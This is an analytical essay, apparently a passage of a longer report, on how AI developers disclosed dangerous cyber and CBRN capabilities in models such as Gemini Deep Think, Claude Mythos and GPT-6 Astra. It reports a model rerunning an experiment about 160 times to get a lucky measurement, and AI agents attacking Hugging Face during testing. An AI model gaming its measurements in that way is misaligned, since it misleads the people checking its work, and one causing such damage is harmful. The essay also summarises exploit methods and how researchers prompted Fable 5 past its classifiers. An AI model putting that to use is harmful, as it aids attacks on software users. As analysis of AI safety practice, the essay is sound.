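Google's main evidence was a survey of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who tried out attack scenarios with Deep Think. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish their numbers, and withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. Deep Think also scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry. Outside testers found its answers specific and sometimes usable, but with errors that only an expert would notice. Anthropic published stronger evidence for Opus 4, including a trial with a control group.

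Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" the critical level and was taking a precautionary approach. It blocked dangerous answers, reviewed usage afterwards and prepared to disable abusive accounts. Although Google didn't call this a precautionary designation, it was effectively one, and was similar in substance to OpenAI's earlier designation of ChatGPT agent.

Google's announcement, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), instead promoted the model's bronze-level performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and its leading benchmark scores. Its one sentence on frontier safety referred generally to evaluations and "planned mitigations for critical capability levels", without mentioning weapons or the alert. The post mentioned that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but subscribers had to open the model card to learn that Google had added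 protections against its use for CBRN weapons.

Journalists did open it. The Decoder reported that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", which overstated Google's finding that the model had reached only the alert threshold. Google's restraint did not prevent the kind of exaggeration that had followed OpenAI's announcement in July.

Google had been quieter still that spring. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and Fortune (2025) found that the card was still missing on 9 April, a week after the company had promised one. Google later identified Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first model to reach its alert threshold for cyberattacks. The published test results are for versions that appear to date from May and June, so the version on sale in April may not have reached the threshold, and nobody outside Google could have checked at the time.

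### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's later models reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical capability level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one example, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas. In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that no critical capability level had yet been reached. She said that if one were, and Google lacked suitable protections, "we would not be launching".

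On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it first to vetted security professionals through its Fairwind Program. This time the danger was part of the launch. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that releasing such capabilities safely required "a phased approach". Google set no date for general availability. It also said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that other leading models had missed. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described the restriction in terms that would appeal to a security team.

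The verdicts on specific thresholds came in longer documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against critical levels and a newer set of "tracked" levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) added to its framework in April 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 217 pages in the report and noted that, according to the summary in the much shorter model card, Google could not rule out various thresholds. So Argon, like Deep Think, carried a precautionary verdict. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's public account of its safety approach, appeared on 13 October, two weeks after the announcement.

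Holding back the model cost Google more than any safeguard it reported for Deep Think, because most customers could not buy the withheld model. Caution about misuse was probably not Google's only reason for holding it back. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* described Google as keen to avoid the kind of conflict with the US government that Anthropic had over its Mythos models, and Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access to models before release.

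### xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

Elon Musk's company xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April 2026. The card introduces the model with claims of leading benchmark results, then assesses its abilities in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under xAI's own framework. Such an assessment is a disclosure, but it is a designation only if the company concludes that the model has crossed a threshold or that it cannot rule this out.

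For Meta and the Chinese developers, the available comparison concerns testing. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table published in July 2025 by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists an uplift trial only for Anthropic. The companies without one include Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, but also OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both soon told the public that they could not rule out biological danger. A missing trial is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would designate its model, and the table does not show that Meta or the Chinese companies stayed silent about dangerous capabilities. The contrast between heavily and lightly publicized designations has to rest mostly on Google.

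### Why a developer might stay silent

The simplest reason is that the model is weaker. That fits OpenAI's earlier launches, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex each missed at least one of the company's cyber thresholds. It does not fit Deep Think, because Google could not rule out the critical level and reported that Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, compared with 20.3% for OpenAI's o3.

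The companies' frameworks explain much more of the difference in publicity. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, where doubt alone was enough, Google's finding would have produced an ASL-3 announcement. Google's framework has a category for such a model while experts keep studying it. The frameworks also differ on cybersecurity. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of OpenAI's warning tests, the company treated it as High, whereas Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had passed its alert threshold, was still below the critical level. Google may well be right, since an early warning is supposed to leave time for a closer look. But a similar result makes headlines for one company and appears as a table entry for another, and the phrase "early warning alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1" was never likely to attract the press.

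Each company writes its own framework, though, so this cannot be the whole answer. Companies may want to avoid the duties that come with a designation, particularly after the Midas Project showed in February 2026 how critics could use one. That motive does not explain Deep Think well. Google had already met the security standard required at the critical level and had installed protections against misuse, so declaring the level reached would have added little to its obligations. A wish to avoid alarm is a better explanation, because Google was selling Deep Think inside a consumer app, where a sentence about weapons might have alarmed customers. There is no direct evidence of this motive, and Google may have thought that the model card was the proper place for the designation. Google also sometimes gives its policy changes little publicity. The April 2026 revision of its framework was the first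 to appear without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk.

| Launch | Danger | Where the developer put the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN weapons | A clause in the launch post, a separate safety post and a TIME exclusive |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | A section of the launch post, and the system card |
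| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN weapons | The model card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | A late section of the launch post, the system card, and the chief executive's post on X |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Several, with cyberattacks the most prominent | Restricted access at launch; thresholds in the model card and safety report |

Google's treatment of Deep Think is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers will advertise any danger they can find. It is still plausible that they advertise the dangerous capabilities customers want. Plenty of companies will pay for a model that finds software flaws, and few want one that knows about pathogens. Google said almost nothing about Deep Think's biological abilities and a great deal about Argon's skill at finding flaws, and OpenAI listed a hacking score among its selling points.

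Opus 4 is an obvious exception to the pattern, because its danger was biological and Anthropic took the story to TIME. The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Google and OpenAI were both opening access programmes for security professionals, who can only apply to a programme they have heard of. Software makers can also start patching earlier if they know that attackers may soon have better tools. A warning about pathogens gives most readers nothing comparable to do.

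## Claude Mythos Preview and the restricted release of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it called its most capable yet, and said it would not sell the model to the public. It gave access only to organisations it had chosen, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon almost six months later.

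Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The whole announcement was about this danger, whereas a year earlier Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4 had mentioned ASL-3 in a single clause.

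### Partners and price

The launch partners were three big cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google), the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and also Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, such as searching their own code for flaws or testing whether an intruder could get into their systems.

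Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block any requests, because it wanted trusted defenders to have the model's full abilities.

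Some partners also had a commercial interest in the model. On the day of the announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) promoted the model to Amazon's cloud customers as "a fundamentally new model class", although most of them could not buy it.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to reach the same level soon. It warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. It also admitted that it lacked the safeguards for a general release, because it still had to get better at detecting and blocking the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new protections first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

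In the announcement, Anthropic wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", and added in the same sentence that it eventually wanted customers to be able to use "Mythos-class models at scale". It did not use the words "too dangerous". Two months later, Fortune claimed in a photo caption that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The press had made much the same claim about OpenAI and GPT-2. Anyone who read only the caption would think the June release reversed Anthropic's position, although Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to sell models of this class.

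The restriction was not a dangerous-capability designation in the strict sense. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had assessed risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, but not cyberattacks. It concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low".

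No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, so the restriction is better evidence of real concern than the ASL-3 protections, which its policy largely required. But there was also no written threshold for ending the restriction, so outsiders could check the June release only against Anthropic's own judgement that its safeguards had become good enough.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much stronger model changed its view of the risks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company missed its own deadline for publishing one. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic published the system card.

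### How the model found flaws

Anthropic's researchers published their methods the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. To avoid finding the same bug repeatedly, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain interesting bugs. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

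The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has acknowledged receiving. Its code checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start, so an attacker could send a start value about two billion away from any genuine one. The comparison then overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the same number as both below one limit and above another. It deleted the only entry in the list, tried to add to the empty list and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues found the flaw in a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

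The announcement also highlighted a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Finding it was impressive, but the researchers did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack, so the discovery is weak evidence of danger.

The evidence on exploits was much stronger. The researchers had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, they graded the worst crash each model could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once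 and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked the model for an attack overnight and found a complete, working one in the morning. This is an anecdote, not an uplift study, but these engineers could not easily have done the work themselves.

The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws rested on less evidence. Professional contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if that agreement held, the remaining reports contained over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the contractors first, so the 198 may not have been typical. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic could not describe the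 others without helping attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so it could later prove it had written them by April. That was a reasonable way to handle secrecy, but in the meantime readers had to take the number on trust.

### Outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves an attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version of the model and covered it, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in *How fast is autonomous AI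 cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not reported | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to be confident that a rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a real improvement. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about one time in five. It also completed Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely.

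GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview, an internal Anthropic checkpoint that was weaker than the version Glasswing partners received. The Decoder reported the tie, and sceptics took it as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, although the comparison did not involve the stronger version.

AISI's results also varied by task. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was hardly ahead on the easier exercises, and UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that several rivals scored about as well. Its advantage appeared when it had to carry out a long chain of steps without help.

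Neither simulated network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is a much weaker finding than the claim about every major operating system, but the two concern different skills, because taking over a bank's network requires stealth and finding a flaw in a browser does not.

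Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the partners' version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and some of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, a three-month lead, the low end of the interval, means the model was more than the next routine improvement.

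### What software makers reported

Benchmarks do not show whether the model helps people who maintain real software. Several Glasswing members published accounts of using it, which Epoch AI collected. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but saw no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks wrote that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks. Both Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to fix first. Amazon's cloud division was more restrained, reporting that the model had helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code.

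These companies received free credits, and Amazon and Palo Alto Networks sell products that benefit from customers worrying about AI attacks. The number of flaws that software makers publicly register is a measure that depends less on the companies' opinions. Among 21 large organisations, high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, but also with a large increase in spending on finding flaws, including Anthropic's $100 million. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

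The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, reported much less. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and several AI scanners had already searched it. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found problems at a more advanced level than those earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because so little was left to find, so the result is better evidence about how much the model improves on other AI tools than about its value to a neglected project.

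The startup AISLE claimed that even some small models whose weights anyone can download recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had published as examples. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for one, especially when it is already known to exist. Still, a defender or attacker who could afford to run a cheap model over every file might find much of what Mythos Preview found.

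Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits and possibly a modest one in finding flaws, where earlier models were already strong. In finding flaws, its advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. In April, Anthropic had led with the number of flaws found, which made a more memorable headline but was the weaker part of its case. By May its emphasis was closer to Epoch's. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete chains of attack.

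### The critics

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates or compared the model with the tools that security teams already use.

Anthropic gave no overall false-positive rate covering all types of flaw, so a software maker could not estimate how many hours its staff would spend checking the model's reports. Anthropic had concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. Its researchers had met no false alarms in FFmpeg, and all 112 of the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox were real. The 89% agreement on severity measures how the contractors rated the reports, not how many they threw out. Curl's count of four false alarms in five reports is discouraging, though its maintainers did not think there were many false alarms, and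 Cloudflare agreed.

Khlaaf's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview mainly with its own earlier models. The FFmpeg example showed that one flaw had been missed by automated testing, but not how many flaws such testing or a team of human auditors would find for the same money. Nobody has published that comparison, and the curl result is the closest thing to it.

Gary Marcus called the announcement overblown. That criticism fits the claims about discovery better than the claims about exploits, which Epoch AI's index, AISI's simulations and Anthropic's own Firefox test all support. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with GPT-2, the only earlier model he knew of that its developer had initially withheld from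 the public entirely. He thought that OpenAI had acted in 2019 on a general precautionary principle, whereas a public release of Mythos Preview would have let anyone with a credit card collect attacks on nearly all the world's software. "Nearly all" goes further than the published evidence, but he was right that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, could point to particular attacks.

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Two months earlier he had publicised the High rating of OpenAI's own GPT-5.3-Codex. He had a commercial interest in the criticism, but that doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic's announcement included charts of record coding scores and an argument for keeping America's lead in AI, so it would have worked as an advertisement whatever Anthropic intended.

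Anthropic was less boastful in the system card. It reported that the model had repeated the same experiment about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement and had made up a programming function in a tutorial. Early claims inside the company that the model had made major research contributions turned out to be overstated. Anthropic also reported that its models' capabilities had been improving faster than before, but argued at length that AI had not caused the acceleration. A company that wanted only to impress would have left much of this out, though the card is more than 240 pages long and few customers read documents of that length.

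Other sceptics suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had presented a rationing problem as a safety decision. No public document confirms this, but it is plausible for a model priced at $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's behaviour in the summer also suggests that computing power was scarce, or at least expensive. When it sold a later model of this class to the public, it capped subscribers' use of the model at half their weekly allowance and soon planned to charge them separately for it. According to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), Anthropic postponed that change by a few days after complaints.

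A shortage of computing power does not fully explain the restriction. A company with no other concern could have sold the model to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic instead gave away up to $100 million of usage and forbade its partners to use the model for ordinary programming, a much larger market. Anthropic may have been both cautious and short of computing power. If so, the restriction cost it less revenue than it appeared to, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

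### Fable 5 and the 18-day suspension

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without those safeguards, available to a small number of trusted partners. It was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* put the price at around half that of Mythos Preview and twice that of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship.

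Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was nearly right. Fable 5 still had those capabilities, but classifiers restricted access to them, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered any request they flagged. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number working on these safeguards. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It expected this to frustrate users.

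Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models, in an order that *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Moon (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

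The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sold Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In a response quoted in The Insider's Russian-language news report *Власти США потребовали от Anthropic закрыть иностранцам доступ к двум ИИ-моделям*, Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the threat to national security, described the flaws as minor and already known, and called the matter a misunderstanding.

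Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. AISLE had made a similar argument about Mythos Preview in the spring, and Anthropic was now using it to defend a release. The two positions are compatible if the danger lies in building difficult exploits, as Cheng and colleagues had written in May, but they are harder to reconcile with an announcement that had put the discovery of flaws first.

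The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine programming.

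IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, had rerun its programming tests and found that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many requests now went to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those figures. Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable 5. The government approved it for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners when Fable 5 came back.

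### Whether the June release showed hype

In June, Anthropic began selling the public a model stronger than the one it had held back in April. Such a quick release is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had invented or inflated the danger for publicity. It would also follow if Anthropic had been sincere and had built safeguards that worked, because it had announced that plan in April. The release date alone therefore cannot show whether Anthropic was sincere, and what it sold and what it continued to withhold are better evidence.

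Anthropic continued to withhold the ability it had warned about. Fable 5 customers got the general improvement in reasoning and programming, but requests for help with attacks went to a weaker model. The classifiers blocked more than Anthropic had planned in April, when it expected to allow ordinary searches for flaws. The extra blocking lost Anthropic money and goodwill, and it was in place before the government intervened. That makes it better evidence of sincerity than the classifier added at the end of June, when Anthropic needed the controls lifted.

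There is less evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the public had only three days to try before the suspension. Anthropic also reported that government researchers who tested the safeguards considered them extraordinarily strong. That is more reassuring, though it is Anthropic's account of their opinion. Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers almost immediately, but what they obtained was minor. Epoch AI thought in June that wide access to the unprotected abilities would probably force software makers to patch much faster to avoid a wave of successful attacks. If that is right, the safeguards were needed.

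The two months also had some value because software makers used them to find and register far more flaws than usual, although maintainers cannot have patched everything on Anthropic's list. The head start was shorter than the restriction because OpenAI had meanwhile launched GPT-5.5, which matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's main simulation but did not match the version that Anthropic's partners had.

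The June release looks much more like Anthropic carrying out its plan than like evidence that its earlier caution was a bluff. The hype came from what Anthropic emphasized. It gave the greatest prominence to a count of flaws that outsiders could not check, and it let a phrase it had not used become the popular account of its reasons. It also gained a brand, since the press introduced Fable 5 as the first Mythos-class model that ordinary customers could use, and those customers already knew the name from a model they could not have.

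Six months after the first announcement, Anthropic still did not openly sell the abilities without safeguards. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, through which security professionals can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer blocks. Glasswing members would move to a tier called Specialized Access.

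## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's first Critical cyber designation, 2026

Four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a decision that Sam Altman called "fear-based marketing", OpenAI began issuing warnings about its own GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that was not yet on sale. In July 2026, between the two announcements, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, so the public already had evidence beyond OpenAI's word that its models could do damage.

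### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and it published no scores. It said it was going public for transparency, so that the public and the security community would know about a possible shift in what models could do. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

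On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it briefed reporters and declared that Astra met the Critical definition. Two days later it began the rollout, claiming state-of-the-art results and limiting the advanced cyber functions to a small group.

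Customers could read three posts about Astra's danger before they could try the model, and a company might use the same sequence to build anticipation for a product. OpenAI also had another reason to speak early, because it was stopping work across its laboratory and asking government agencies to test the model. The news might well have leaked, as news of a later model did in September. The sequence still looked odd to outsiders. Fadilpašić (2026) headlined a report *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* and added that the company "releases it anyway".

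### The evidence behind the firmer verdict

The first score OpenAI gave on 1 September, 100% on ExploitBench, was its weakest evidence. In this test, a model has to turn each of 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. The flaws were public, so Astra may have read about them during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra could not exploit its assigned flaw and used a different published one that it recalled.

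OpenAI then built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unreported flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that Astra fully succeeded in only 31.5% of attempts on flaws from those months.

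The trials against current products bear more directly on the Critical definition, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself at once.

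Astra built a working attack against a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that they had given it a build without some of the protections in the finished product. They told it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This was a minor human intervention, since the experts supplied the target but no method. Astra also attacked the core of a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

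| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software of the kind that OpenAI uses to contain running code | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
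| FrontierCyber, hardest tier (Irregular) | The same, at the most difficult level | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The security company Irregular, which had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database service. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

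That last finding appears to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular may have set a stricter standard for "fully hardened". Outsiders cannot compare the two standards because OpenAI withheld the names and settings of its targets, with good reason, to protect users who had not yet patched them. The Critical definition also requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described two of its own. The designation is reasonable once Irregular's discoveries are included, but it depended on OpenAI's judgement of what number counts as "many".

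This was still much better evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier designations, which came mainly from written questions and simulated attacks. Astra broke into products that people use, and the makers of those products received reports they can check.

In the same document, OpenAI also gave Astra a weaker designation, treating it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution because it passed three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one of the three, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, and passed only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer in case the model could have answered the question. OpenAI thought that two of the three might no longer distinguish between strong models. It said that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion, and judged that Astra fell short of Critical in biology.

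### Selling the model and keeping back its functions

OpenAI sold Astra but restricted some uses, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 in June. At launch, customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not for writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI gave the full abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI thus passed up the publicity that Anthropic had gained by naming its launch partners.

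A wider set of vetted defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit without the programme and 92% with it. Defenders use these exploits to confirm that a flaw matters. For simulated attacks on a client's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some requests remained off limits, and Astra completed only 3.5% of those in a separate test of advanced cyber work. The exploit results that OpenAI displayed on 1 September came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, so most buyers could not use the abilities they read about.

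By the time Altman criticised Anthropic, or soon afterwards, OpenAI was restricting several of its own products. Besides the identity checks that came with GPT-5.3-Codex, it limited access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, and to cybersecurity models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. It justified the limits in both fields in much the same way, saying that the same techniques can serve good and bad ends. It therefore refuses the riskiest help to the general public and gives more of it to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI began planning for this before any of its models reached High in cybersecurity, by treating each new model as though it might reach that level.

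Altman's April remark is therefore hard to read as an objection to restricted access itself. He could more fairly have objected to the publicity or to the lack of a written threshold, although by September the objection to publicity applied to OpenAI too.

The restriction also supports OpenAI's cybersecurity business. Forlini reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Late in the year, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* named prominent users: NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens in a month.

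Some of that work produced results that others can verify. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the makers have published fixes for all four. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed. In a joint review of 27 software projects by ENISA and its sister body CERT-EU, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 reported issues they assessed, though that review also used other companies' models. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the programme, but they support its claim that defenders had a use for abilities it would not sell openly.

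### What the designation cost

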